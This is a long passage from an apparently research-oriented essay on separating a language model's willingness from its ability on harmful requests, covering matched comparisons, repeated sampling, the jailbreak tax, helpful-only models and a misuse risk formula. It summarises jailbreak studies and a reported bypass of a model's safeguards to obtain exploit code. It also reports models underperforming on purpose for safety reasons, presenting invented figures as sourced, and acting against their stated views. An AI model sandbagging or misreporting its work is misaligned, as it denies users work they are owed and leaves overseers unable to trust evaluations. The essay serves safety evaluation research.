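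Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests, 40 easy and 60 hard. Before reasoning training, a model answers all the easy ones with a quality of 0.80 and refuses all the hard ones. After training, it answers all the easy ones with a quality of 0.90 and 40 of the hard ones with a quality of 0.40.

Every answer that has a counterpart from before training improved by 0.10. The model's q still fell from 0.80 to (40 × 0.90 + 40 × 0.40) / 80 = 0.65, but only because the model started answering harder requests. A reader who saw only that p rose from 40% to 80% and q fell would probably conclude that the model had become more willing and less able.

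The same mistake affects the combined score S, which is p × q and rises here from 0.32 to 0.52. The averaging method splits this rise into 0.29 from willingness and −0.09 from ability. Comparing the answers request by request shows instead that better answers to the easy requests add 40 × 0.10 / 100 = 0.04 to the score, and new answers to the hard ones add 40 × 0.40 / 100 = 0.16.

The error can also make a model look more capable than it is. If a model averages 0.80 on 40 easy requests and 0.30 on 40 hard ones, its q is 0.55. Safety training that made it refuse the hard ones would raise q to 0.80 without making the model more capable.

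Real models refuse some kinds of request much more often than others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. On average, the models complied at least partly with 21% of the prompts, with individual models ranging from 8% to 38%. They failed to comply with 95% of the requests about violent crimes but only 47% of those for specialised advice, so specialised advice would weigh far more heavily in a typical model's q.

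Reasoning training can make a model less safe in some categories and safer in others. On AIR-Bench, *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* found that Llama 3.3 was more than 20 percentage points safer than its distilled version, R1-70b, on security risks and operational misuse, but 11 points less safe on hate and toxicity. The overall gap was only 6.9 points. If each model's harmful answers were averaged, R1-70b's would therefore include a larger share of help with security attacks and a smaller share of hate speech than Llama 3.3's.

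### Four groups of requests

Researchers can avoid the problem by sorting the requests according to what both models did.

| Group | Number in the example | Answers available |
|---|---|---|
| Both models answer | 40 easy | One from each model |
| Only the original model answers | 0 | The original model's |
| Only the reasoning model answers | 40 hard | The reasoning model's |
| Neither model answers | 20 hard | None |

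The change in S then has three parts:

change in S = (B × d + R × r − O × o) / n

Here n is the number of requests in the test. B is the number that both models answer, and d is the average improvement on those requests. R is the number that only the reasoning model answers, with average quality r, and O is the number that only the original model answers, with average quality o. This split doesn't require choosing weights, unlike the split into p and q.

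It still doesn't completely separate willingness from ability, because the new answers depend on both. Suppose the original model would have reached a quality of 0.30 on the 40 hard requests if it had tried. Greater willingness alone would then have added 0.12 to S, and only the remaining 0.04 of the 0.16 would come from better answers.

The two compliance rates don't determine the size of the groups. With rates of 40% and 80% on 100 requests, the models could have as few as 20 answered requests in common or as many as 40. The range is wider for AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 requests. Based on the safety rates in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Llama 3.3 and R1-70b could both have given unsafe responses to between about 60 and 2,680 requests. For DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the range is about 550 to 2,760. The low ends are unlikely because related models tend to refuse many of the same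 requests, but a study should publish the number of requests that both models answered.

### The same problem in medical trials

Statisticians met this problem in trials where some patients die before doctors can measure the outcome. Frangakis and Rubin (2002) introduced the standard framework in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*. They sort subjects into groups, called principal strata, by what would happen to each subject under each treatment.

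*Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) works through an invented drug trial in which the outcome is quality of life after two years. The last column of the table adds the matching group of requests.

| Patients | Share | Quality of life with the drug | Without it | Matching requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 20% | 900 | 700 | Both models answer |
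| Survive only with the drug | 40% | 600 | – | Only the reasoning model answers |
| Survive only without it | 20% | – | 800 | Only the original model answers |
| Die either way | 20% | – | – | Neither model answers |

The drug raises quality of life by 200 among patients who would survive with or without it, the only patients with an outcome under both treatments. But it seems to make life slightly worse if we compare all the survivors, because the average is 700 for those who took the drug and 750 for those who didn't, and these are different groups of people. Comparing q between two models makes the same mistake as comparing all the survivors.

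The solution works because a treatment can't change a patient's principal stratum. Whether a patient would survive with the drug and whether they would survive without it are both settled before the trial begins, so Frangakis and Rubin can treat the strata like age groups. The idea of studying only patients who would survive either way is older, and *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) traces it to work by Robins in 1986.

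Researchers can send the same request to both models and see which group it falls into. This is a large advantage over clinical trials, where each patient gets either the drug or the alternative, so nobody can observe which group the patient belongs to. In Rubin's example, the data alone show only that the effect on patients who would survive under either treatment lies between −200 and 200.

The parallel also fails for the unobserved outcomes. Rubin insists that a dead patient's quality of life is undefined rather than missing, but a model that refuses may well have been able to write an answer, and researchers can sometimes get it to do so.

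Trial analysts often simplify their task by assuming that the treatment never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes this assumption for a programme of remote care, where it is plausible. For language models, the equivalent assumption is that reasoning training never makes a model refuse a request it used to answer. The results for hate and toxicity show that this assumption can't be relied on. R1-70b scored higher than Llama 3.3 in that category, so it must have responded safely to some requests that Llama 3.3 had answered unsafely.

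Some trials avoid the strata by giving dead patients a fixed score, much as S gives refusals a zero. Rubin objects that this requires a judgement about how death compares with poor health. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) notes that the causal effect on such a score is well defined but mixes the effect on survival with the effect on the outcome. S has the same problem. Zero is easier to defend for a refusal than for a death, since a refusal gives the user no harmful help.

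### What a matched comparison leaves out

A matched comparison uses only the requests that both models answer, as Zhou and colleagues did for their AIR-Bench ratings. Both averages then cover the same requests, so a change in the mix can't affect the result. In the example with easy and hard requests, a matched comparison would give the correct improvement of 0.10.

Comparing only the requests where both models gave harmful responses can leave out the most dangerous requests, because the more cautious model may refuse them. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, for example, the classifier flagged 13 of R1's responses about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, but only one of V3's. Such a comparison would drop at least 12 of those 13 responses, and so most of the evidence about the subject where R1's answers might do the most damage.

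Statisticians have a similar worry about principal strata. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* points out that if few or no patients would survive under both treatments, the treatment effect on those patients may be of little use for decisions. Similarly, knowing exactly which requests both models answer does not make the comparison more informative if that set is small or contains only harmless requests. A study should at least report how many requests the matched set contains and how they differ from the rest of the test.

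The matched set also changes with the pair of models. On AIR-Bench, the more cautious model was Llama 3.3 in its pair and the reasoning model, R1, in the DeepSeek pair. The two comparisons therefore cover different requests, and the size of the improvement in one pair is weak evidence of the size in the other. A developer who compares successive versions with the same original has this problem with each new version. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) describes the medical equivalent, in which the group of patients who would survive under either treatment changes between follow-ups.

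Comparing only the requests that both models answered harmfully, rather than all those both attempted, introduces another bias. On AIR-Bench, Zhou and colleagues counted a response as safe if it contained nothing that helped with the harmful request. A chat model's failed attempt would therefore have counted as safe, which would exclude the request from the comparison even if the reasoning model had answered it well. Ability may have improved most on these excluded requests. It is better to compare all the requests that both models attempted and give failed attempts a quality score of zero.

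Labelling errors can put requests in the wrong group. Li and colleagues' automatic judge agreed with people on 95 of 100 responses about whether the model had complied fully, partly or not at all. If a judge mislabels 5% of each model's responses and the errors are independent, nearly 10% of requests have at least one wrong label. Partial refusals are the hardest to label. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators agreed on only 48.57% of them, and the automatic labels identified about 42%. Li and colleagues' annotators agreed on every response, probably helped by a rule to judge what the model delivered and ignore what it claimed to be doing.

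A matched result is most informative when reported alongside a result for the whole test. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) report both in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, a study of models trained to flatter users. They sent each model 296 harmful requests, first plainly and then with a line pressing the model to comply. They could measure how often pressure overturned a refusal only on requests the model had refused in plain form, and these differed between models. They therefore compared pairs of models on the requests both had refused, and also reported each model's refusal rate over all 296. They kept repetitive or unclear responses in the total but counted them as neither refusals nor harmful answers.

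### Repeated samples of the same request

Most models choose each token partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request and then answer it on the next try. For some prompts in the tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues, the standard deviation of the scores was close to 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that happens only if about half the responses score near 0 and the other half near 1. Other prompts led to a refusal every time, especially in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

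If a study takes one response per request, this randomness looks like an effect of training. Suppose a model answers each of 40 requests half the time. If researchers run it twice and sort the requests as though they had tested two models, they should expect about ten requests in each of the four groups. About 20 requests would seem to have switched between answer and refusal, although the model had not changed. Running the original model twice and publishing the result would show how much switching to expect from chance.

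Repeated sampling also lets the matched comparison include some requests that the cautious model usually refuses. A model that answers a request 20% of the time has an 89% chance of answering it at least once in ten tries. Researchers should average the quality of each model's answers to a request before averaging over requests. Otherwise, the requests that a model answers most often will dominate its average again.

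Each sampled response should have its own chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues drew 25 responses from five chains, but when the chain determines whether the model answers or refuses, those 25 give little more information than five independent responses. With five independent responses, a model that answers half the time still has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing to always answer or always refuse.

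Wang and colleagues avoided randomness in their refusal tests by having the model always pick its most likely next token. This makes a comparison repeatable but gives only one of the many responses users might receive.

Responses to the same request resemble each other, so confidence intervals that treat them all as independent are too narrow. A sounder method is to repeatedly draw requests at random from the test, with replacement, and recalculate the result each time, keeping all of both models' responses to each request together. Wang and colleagues used this kind of paired resampling to compare levels of flattery across versions of a model.

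### Difficulty and severity

Reporting easy and hard requests separately would have prevented the confusion in the opening example. On easy requests, p stays at 100% and q rises from 0.80 to 0.90. On hard requests, p rises from 0% to 67%, and q, previously unknown, is 0.40.

Researchers should rate difficulty without using either model's results. Rubin makes a similar point about trials, where a measurement taken before treatment can reveal much about which stratum each patient belongs to. In his example, patients' quality of life at the start separates all four strata and reveals the true effect. Measurements taken after treatment are less helpful because the treatment may have changed them. If researchers called a request hard because the original model had failed at it, some of the later improvement would be an artefact of that choice. They could instead ask experts how long a skilled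 person with internet access would need to find a correct answer.

Severity is how much damage a good answer could do, and it should be rated separately from difficulty. Forging an obscure certificate may be difficult but fairly harmless, while a dangerous act may require only simple instructions. A combined rating would hide the most important change for safety, which is when a model starts giving usable answers to severe requests. Weighting answers by severity and publishing only the total would bring back the problem with S, since many slightly better answers about minor fraud could offset a new refusal to help with a weapon.

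Dividing requests by both difficulty and severity leaves few in each group. R1's 13 flagged responses came from only 28 requests, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 30% to 64%. Most tests can probably support only two or three levels each of difficulty and severity. Researchers should fix the levels before they see any responses, so that they can't choose the boundaries that give the most striking result.

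### A minimum table

The table below breaks down the easy-and-hard example in enough detail to separate the effects. It assumes all the easy requests are lower severity and half of the hard ones are higher severity. Each answered request is counted in only one group, and the average answer quality appears beside each count.

| Requests | Both answer: number, quality before and after | Only the original answers: number, quality | Only the reasoning model answers: number, quality | Neither answers |
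|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, lower severity (40) | 40, from 0.80 to 0.90 | 0, – | 0, – | 0 |
| Hard, lower severity (30) | 0, – | 0, – | 20, 0.50 | 10 |
| Hard, higher severity (30) | 0, – | 0, – | 20, 0.30 | 10 |
| All (100) | 40, from 0.80 to 0.90 | 0, – | 40, 0.40 | 20 |

Readers can calculate all the usual figures from this breakdown. The reasoning model answered 40 + 40 = 80 requests, so its p is 80%. Its q, the average over those 80, is 0.65, and its S is 0.52. The breakdown also shows that 20 of the newly answered requests are severe, which readers could not learn from p or q.

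A study should also report the number of partial refusals and failed attempts for each model, the number of samples per request, and a confidence interval for each difference. If it takes several samples per request, it also needs a rule for assigning requests to groups, such as counting a request as answered if the model attempts it in at least half of the samples. A file with the ratings for every request and sample would let readers try other rules. The file could identify requests by number and omit the responses, so it would contain no harmful instructions.

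Even a complete table can't show how well the original model would have answered the 40 hard requests that only the reasoning model attempted. If its answers would also have scored 0.40, reasoning training made the model more willing to answer these requests but no better at answering them. If they would have scored 0.10, most of the harm in the new answers depends on the model's greater ability as well as its willingness. To find out, researchers have to get the original model to answer the requests it refused.

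## Measuring ability with refusals removed

Researchers have two ways to find out what a model would have written in place of a refusal. They can give the harmful requests to a version of the model that does not refuse, or give the ordinary model harmless questions that require similar knowledge. Either way, the model attempts every question, so the compliance rate (p) is 100% and the average score depends only on the quality of the answers.

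This estimates how well the original model would have answered the 40 hard requests that only the reasoning model attempted, a number missing from the example with 40 easy and 60 hard requests. The table divides the 0.20 rise in the combined score S for three possible values of that number.

| Quality the original model would have reached on the 40 hard requests | Rise from willingness | Rise from ability |
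|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The willingness column counts the new answers at the quality the original model would have reached, and the ability column contains the rest of the rise. This split still depends on the convention of counting willingness first. Counting ability first would give 0.16 and 0.04 in every row, because a better answer to a request that the model refuses adds nothing to S.

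### Two experiments on jailbreaks

Souly and colleagues used both methods to test whether jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. They could not do this by sending harmful requests to ordinary chat models, because a jailbreak changes both how often such a model refuses and how well it answers.

They first sent all 313 forbidden prompts to Dolphin, the model without safety training, under each of 37 jailbreaks. Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, so a jailbreak should not make it more willing. If its StrongREJECT score is lower under one jailbreak than another, the reason should be a loss of ability. For each jailbreak, they compared Dolphin's score with the non-refusal rate of three safety-trained models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in these models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin.

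Souly and colleagues then tested the jailbreaks on GPT-4o with 171 harmless questions drawn at random from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Similarly, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals of harmful requests tended to lower GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions.

The agreement between the experiments is reassuring because they have different weaknesses. Dolphin received the harmful requests themselves, but its scores come from a judge that can mistake a confident wrong answer for a good one. MMLU avoids that problem because it has an answer key, though its questions are harmless.

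However, both experiments measure willingness by string matching, which counts gibberish as willingness, so some of the relationship may come from how willingness is measured. The MMLU sample also has only 171 questions, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and small differences between jailbreaks mean little.

The same logic applies to reasoning training. If a chat model and the reasoning model made from it both attempt every question, a difference between their scores can't come from refusals.

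### The jailbreak tax

Jailbreaking both models might seem a cheaper way to remove refusals, since it needs no new training. But the comparison would be fair only if the jailbreak left both models' ability intact, or at least reduced it equally. Nikolić and colleagues measured this reduction and named it the jailbreak tax. It is the share of a model's baseline accuracy that disappears when a jailbreak gets it to answer:

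jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

Baseline accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly before anyone makes it refuse them. Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions it did not refuse. A tax of 0% means the jailbroken answers are as accurate as the baseline, and a tax of 100% means they are all wrong.

The measure requires questions that a model refuses but that have known answers. Nikolić and colleagues obtained such questions by instructing or fine-tuning models to refuse harmless subjects. They used 1,000 school mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity.

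Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the mathematics problems. When instructed to refuse mathematics, it refused 99.6% of them. The most damaging jailbreak had a jailbreak tax of about 91%, so the model got only about 93.9% × (1 − 0.91) = 8.5% of the problems it answered right. A test that counted only refusals would have scored every answer as a success for the attacker, whether or not it was correct.

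Some other jailbreaks barely reduced the model's accuracy. The loss therefore came from the jailbreaks themselves, because if the instructions or training to refuse had caused it, accuracy would have dropped under every jailbreak.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between a jailbreak's success rate and the size of its tax, which does not fit well with the pattern Souly and colleagues found in the StrongREJECT experiments. But Nikolić and colleagues tested only eight kinds of jailbreak, too few to rule out a moderate relation. String matching may also have created part of the StrongREJECT pattern.

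The formula has its own selection problem, because baseline accuracy covers all the questions and jailbroken accuracy covers only those the model answers. Suppose a model normally solves all of 50 easy problems and 30 of 50 hard ones, for a baseline of 80%. Under a jailbreak, it answers only the easy problems and gets 40 right, which is also 80%, so the calculated tax is zero. Calculating the baseline on the same 50 easy problems would raise it to 100% and give the correct tax of 20%.

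Larger models lost no less accuracy than smaller ones in these tests, which included Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Newer models may differ. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. The two models differ in much more than reasoning, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of reasoning training. These percentages are also not directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because Zhu and colleagues calculate accuracy over all the questions, so any refusal would count as a wrong answer.

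A comparison between a chat model and a reasoning model would still be misleading if the jailbreak tax differed between them. Suppose both would get 80% of the answers right without a jailbreak, but the chat model loses 33.1% of its accuracy to the jailbreak and the reasoning model loses 7.7%. They would score about 54% and 74%, and a researcher might credit reasoning training with a 20-point improvement that does not exist. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, which would also let them measure the tax on tasks that are actually harmful.

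### Helpful-only models in developers' tests

Developers already make such versions, called helpful-only models, for their own use. They train these models to answer without refusing, mainly to test for dangerous abilities that refusals would hide. Anthropic describes how this works in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which covers the company's tests of the two models before their release in June.

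Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same trained model. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the general public with extra filters that block help in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, and gives a small number of vetted partners access to Mythos 5, which lacks some of those filters. Mythos 5 is still trained to refuse harmful requests, so it differs from the helpful-only version, which has had that training reversed.

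Anthropic used a helpful-only version for tests in which the ordinary model would have refused too often. These included automated tests on known biological weapons, trials with human participants, and sessions in which specialists in biological and chemical defence tried to get help with weapons. For automated tests related to new weapons, Anthropic used the finished Mythos 5. These tests used research problems that are not harmful in themselves, such as predicting whether a modified version of a harmless virus will assemble correctly, so the model had no reason to refuse.

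Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it could make them considerably more likely to succeed than they would be with their other resources alone. The company treats the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical and biological weapons.

The threshold for novel weapons is higher. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose skills are now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The judgment is compatible with the finding about well-resourced groups, because a model can speed up a team of experts without replacing any of them.

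The specialists noticed things in the answers that an automatic judge might miss. Several said that the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. But they found that it rarely came up with new ideas and that its first plans were too optimistic. It sometimes identified a flaw in a request and carried out the request anyway. The chemists reported that it stated quantities with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up, and that they could tell which only by recalculating the figures themselves.

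Even these assessments do not show that an answer would work. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before the release, so the ratings reflect experts' opinions of the written designs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports a similar set of tests and again concludes that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons. It also gives the scale on which the specialists rated the model's help:

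| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search |
| 1 | A basic summary of published work, as from a junior specialist |
| 2 | Specific, usable information that saves an expert meaningful time |
| 3 | Detailed guidance, as from a knowledgeable specialist |
| 4 | Rare and crucial insights, as from a world-leading expert |

This is close to a measure of answer quality (q), except that it rates a whole working session with an expert instead of a single answer. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Experts can evidently disagree about the same model by most of the scale, partly because each asks it for different things. Comparing two models would require several experts, all rating answers to the same requests.

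Anthropic also tested how well the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, because the test used simulated people as targets and seems to have become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between capable models, even with refusals removed.

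### Leftover refusals and side effects

Anthropic's tests measure the finished model's ability only if the helpful-only version is equally capable. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 came from earlier in training. Anthropic expects it to perform broadly like the finished model but did not compare the two directly. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes in one place that all the tests used the final version and in another that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only version, which makes it harder to tell which version produced each score.

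A model can also remain somewhat reluctant after the training. To check for this, Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, read 2,440 records of Mythos 5's tests, including 1,700 from the helpful-only version working on biological tasks. Mythos Preview rated each record for signs of refusal, deliberate errors or half-hearted help, and a researcher read the nine it flagged. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing and then decided to do the task properly. In two more, it decided for safety reasons not to try very hard at one part of the task. The ninth involved no reluctance to do harm.

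Eight cases in 1,700 is about 0.5%. Anthropic argues that this reluctance probably had little effect on its conclusions. The model usually helped fully even after voicing concerns, and it tended to point out the weaknesses in its own work, so an expert would have noticed any holding back. This is plausible, but the check could find only reluctance that showed in the text. A model that gave a slightly worse answer without explaining why would look like a model that knew less. Comparing a model's scores on harmful tasks with its scores on equally hard harmless ones would detect this better.

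Training a model to be helpful-only can change more than its refusals. Anthropic observed that Mythos 5.1 presented guesses as established figures and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Anthropic also said these faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the finished model. If so, tests of the helpful-only version would underestimate the quality of the finished model's answers.

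*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI used for internal tests, recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. This was probably an unintended result of its helpful-only training, and further fine-tuning on harmless data written by people made it worse. By contrast, Anthropic ran about 1,450 automated investigations on the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 and found few significant changes in the model's conduct. The largest were in its apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions matched its stated views. For example, the model would say that an AI should not help with some misuse, and then help with it.

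A side effect of helpful-only training matters less when researchers compare two models that both have it. If the training lowered the quality of a chat model's answers and a reasoning model's answers by 0.05 each, the difference between them would still be correct. But it is quite possible that the training affects the two models unequally, which would distort the comparison. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought in which a leftover tendency to refuse could change the answer, while a chat model has no such stage. Helpful-only training with short, direct answers could also teach a reasoning model to reason less, which would remove part of the ability under study.

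### What harmless questions leave out

Harmless questions avoid these problems because they need no special version of the model. They also have known answers, and researchers can publish everything. However, they may not measure the ability that matters. A model could be excellent at university chemistry but know little about a particular weapon, especially if its developer had removed material on that subject from the training data.

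Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs, drugs and other harmful subjects while keeping the numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems because of its ordinary safety training. To make sure that the rewording hadn't made the problems harder, the researchers reworded each one again with harmless subjects such as unicorns and potions, and kept only those that the model could still solve in this form. Jailbreaks reduced accuracy on the remaining problems by up to 26%. This controls carefully for wording, but the problems test mathematics, so a correct answer to one about bombs doesn't show that a model has any knowledge of explosives.

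The choice of test questions also introduces a bias when measuring the effects of reasoning training. Harmless test questions usually have checkable answers, like the problems used in reasoning RL. A model may therefore improve more on them than on open-ended harmful requests, where success can depend on practical judgement or on knowing an obscure fact. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's fivefold improvement in competition mathematics does not imply that its advice on committing a crime improved as much.

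Models can also guess on multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing gets 25% right. Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.2% on the biosecurity questions before any jailbreak, so if a jailbreak destroyed all its knowledge and left it guessing, its jailbreak tax would be (79.2 − 25) / 79.2, or about 68%. On mathematics problems where the model has to write the number itself, the same loss would give a tax close to 100%. A 60% tax is therefore a much more serious loss on the biosecurity questions than on the mathematics ones.

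Recognising a correct option is also easier than producing a usable plan, which requires the model to decide which steps are necessary, put them in order, and notice if it has left one out. But small gains on single questions can lead to large gains on a plan. If a plan has ten steps that all have to be right, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time independently of the others, the whole plan is right about 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it is right about 60% of the time. A rise of 5 percentage points on a multiple-choice test could therefore accompany a large improvement in the model's plans, or none if the model can't tell which steps a plan needs.

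In its June assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic says that models tend to do worse in real use than on well-defined tests, with software engineering the most familiar example, so it gave less weight to impressive test results. It adds that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes considerable expertise, both in the science and in using language models. An unskilled attacker would therefore probably get less from a model than its scores on harmless questions suggest.

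### An experiment to isolate reasoning RL

The cleanest test would compare two checkpoints of one model, saved just before and just after reasoning RL, with nothing else changed in between. Researchers would make both helpful-only, using the same examples and the same amount of training. They would give both the same harmful requests and have experts grade the answers without knowing which checkpoint wrote them.

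For the result to mean anything, the researchers would have to confirm that both checkpoints now refuse almost nothing, because the same helpful-only training may affect them differently. They should also test each checkpoint on harmless questions before and after that training. If the earlier checkpoint lost 1 percentage point of accuracy and the later one lost 8, comparing their harmful answers would underestimate the benefit of reasoning RL.

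The graders should see only the final answers, because a chain of thought would reveal which model wrote them. Length and layout could also reveal this, and could influence the grades directly. One remedy is to have another model rewrite all the answers in the same plain format, then check that no content has changed. Some requests should be hard for the earlier checkpoint, since otherwise both models would score near the top of the scale.

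Fairly few requests could be enough because both models answer each one. If the difference in quality between the two answers had a standard deviation of 0.3 across requests, 100 requests would give the average improvement to within about 0.06. Detecting an average difference of 0.03 would take roughly 400. The main expenses would be the experts' time and secure storage for the answers.

Researchers could also start with a helpful-only model and apply reasoning RL to it. They would then do the helpful-only training just once, so it could not affect the two checkpoints differently. However, reasoning RL might affect a helpful-only model differently from an ordinary model that still refuses harmful requests, which is the kind developers release.

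If researchers also had the refusal rates of the ordinary checkpoints, they could work out how much of a rise in S came from willingness and how much from ability, as in the table at the start of this section.

None of the work discussed here combines all these elements, though several studies have some of them.

| Work | Compares versions before and after reasoning RL | Removes refusals | Uses expert graders |
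|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, phishing test | No, the pairs differ in other training | Not needed for the open models, which nearly always complied | No |
| Orgad and colleagues | Partly, by following one model family through its training | Yes, in some tests | No |
| Souly and colleagues | No, they varied the prompt | Yes, with Dolphin | No |
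| Anthropic | No | Yes, in most tests involving harmful requests | Yes |

The phishing test comes closest to measuring ability, since refusals can't explain R1's lead over V3. But R1's additional preference training might explain it, and a language model graded the attacks. Cho and colleagues compared the right pairs of models, but their test would measure ability much better if it used helpful-only versions of both models in each pair and expert graders.

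Developers are better placed to do this with the most capable models. Anthropic already saves snapshots throughout training, makes helpful-only versions and pays experts to assess them. But a developer may train a model on mathematics, code and safety in the same round of reinforcement learning, which leaves no snapshot from just before the reasoning training. The developer would then have to run that round twice from the same starting point, once with the reasoning problems and once without them. This would be expensive for a large model but feasible for a small one.

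## What each change means for misuse risk

The combined score S measures how much useful harmful content a model produces. The resulting harm also depends on who asks, how often they try, and what they could have done without the model. A large rise in willingness or ability may therefore have little effect on misuse, while a small one can matter a great deal if it helps people planning serious harm.

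### A simple risk model

A rough estimate of the harm multiplies four quantities:

expected harm = N × a × u × s

N is the number of people who try to use the model for a harmful purpose, and a is the chance that each of them gets an answer. The uplift, u, is how much the answer increases a person's chance of completing the task, compared with using only their other resources. The severity, s, is the damage done each time someone succeeds.

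Suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with a fraud that costs the victim $10,000. Each person has a 20% chance of getting an answer, and an answer raises the chance of success from 5% to 8%. The model then causes 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 6 extra frauds, for a total loss of $60,000. This excludes the 50 frauds that would have succeeded without the model.

In the formula, willingness affects a, and ability mainly affects u. Ability can also affect the other two quantities, because a model known to be good at breaking into computers may attract more people who want to do that, and a better plan may do more damage. A jailbreak may also lower u by making the answer worse, an effect called the jailbreak tax.

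The formula works best when applied to one group of people at a time. Those who try hardest to get an answer may also gain the most from it, and multiplying overall averages would not account for that.

### Why answer quality is not uplift

Uplift is how much having an answer improves a person's chance of success. It can stay small even when answer quality (q), which is measured against the best possible answer, rises a lot. For example, a perfect answer to one of the forbidden prompts of Souly and colleagues saves someone with internet access about an hour at most, so q on those prompts could rise from 0.5 to 1 and barely change anyone's chance of success.

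Uplift also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks includes a hypothetical example. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell, a well-known software vulnerability, in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbreak led a present-day model to produce the same output, it would get the lowest rating, because every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell.

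The scale has four parts, which correspond roughly to the terms of the risk model. Capability gain is close to u, and breadth is the number of different harmful tasks the jailbreak works for. The other two are how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily an attacker could discover it. Both affect how many people obtain useful answers. Anthropic adds the four scores but intends each step of the total to be several times more serious than the last, so adding the scores works much like multiplying the quantities behind them. If the capability gain is zero, the rating ends there, just as u = 0 makes the expected harm zero.

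A case from June 2026 shows how a safeguard can fail without giving attackers much new capability. The US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

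If that is right, the bypass raised a, but u was close to zero. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and a model may find a known vulnerability more easily if someone has already picked out the right code for it to examine. The conclusion would be more convincing if an independent group repeated the comparison.

Uplift also depends on the reader's expertise. Anthropic's scale rates a jailbreak lower if only a few of its many outputs work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to identify them. Suppose half of a model's answers are perfect and half are worthless, so that q is 0.5. An expert could discard the worthless half and benefit almost as much as if q were 1, but a beginner might spend weeks following a worthless answer.

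### One attempt or a hundred

People who want an answer badly enough will ask more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in n attempts is:

a = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attempt fails. The table shows the effect of raising p from 1% to 50%.

| Attempts | Chance of an answer at p = 1% | Chance of an answer at p = 50% | Increase |
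|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50 times |
| 10 | 9.6% | 99.9% | 10 times |
| 100 | 63.4% | Almost 100% | 1.6 times |
| 500 | 99.3% | Almost 100% | Hardly any |

A lower refusal rate makes a large difference to someone who asks once, but much less to someone who tries 100 times and would probably have got an answer anyway. Better answers help both, and if u doubles, the expected harm from each doubles, however many attempts they make.

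The overall effect depends on how many people ask casually and how many are determined. Suppose 10,000 people ask once out of curiosity or anger, and an answer raises each person's chance of completing the task by 0.1 percentage points. Another 100 people are determined enough to try 100 times, and an answer raises each person's chance by 5 points.

| Situation | Extra completed tasks, people who ask once | Extra completed tasks, people who try 100 times | Total |
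|---|---|---|---|
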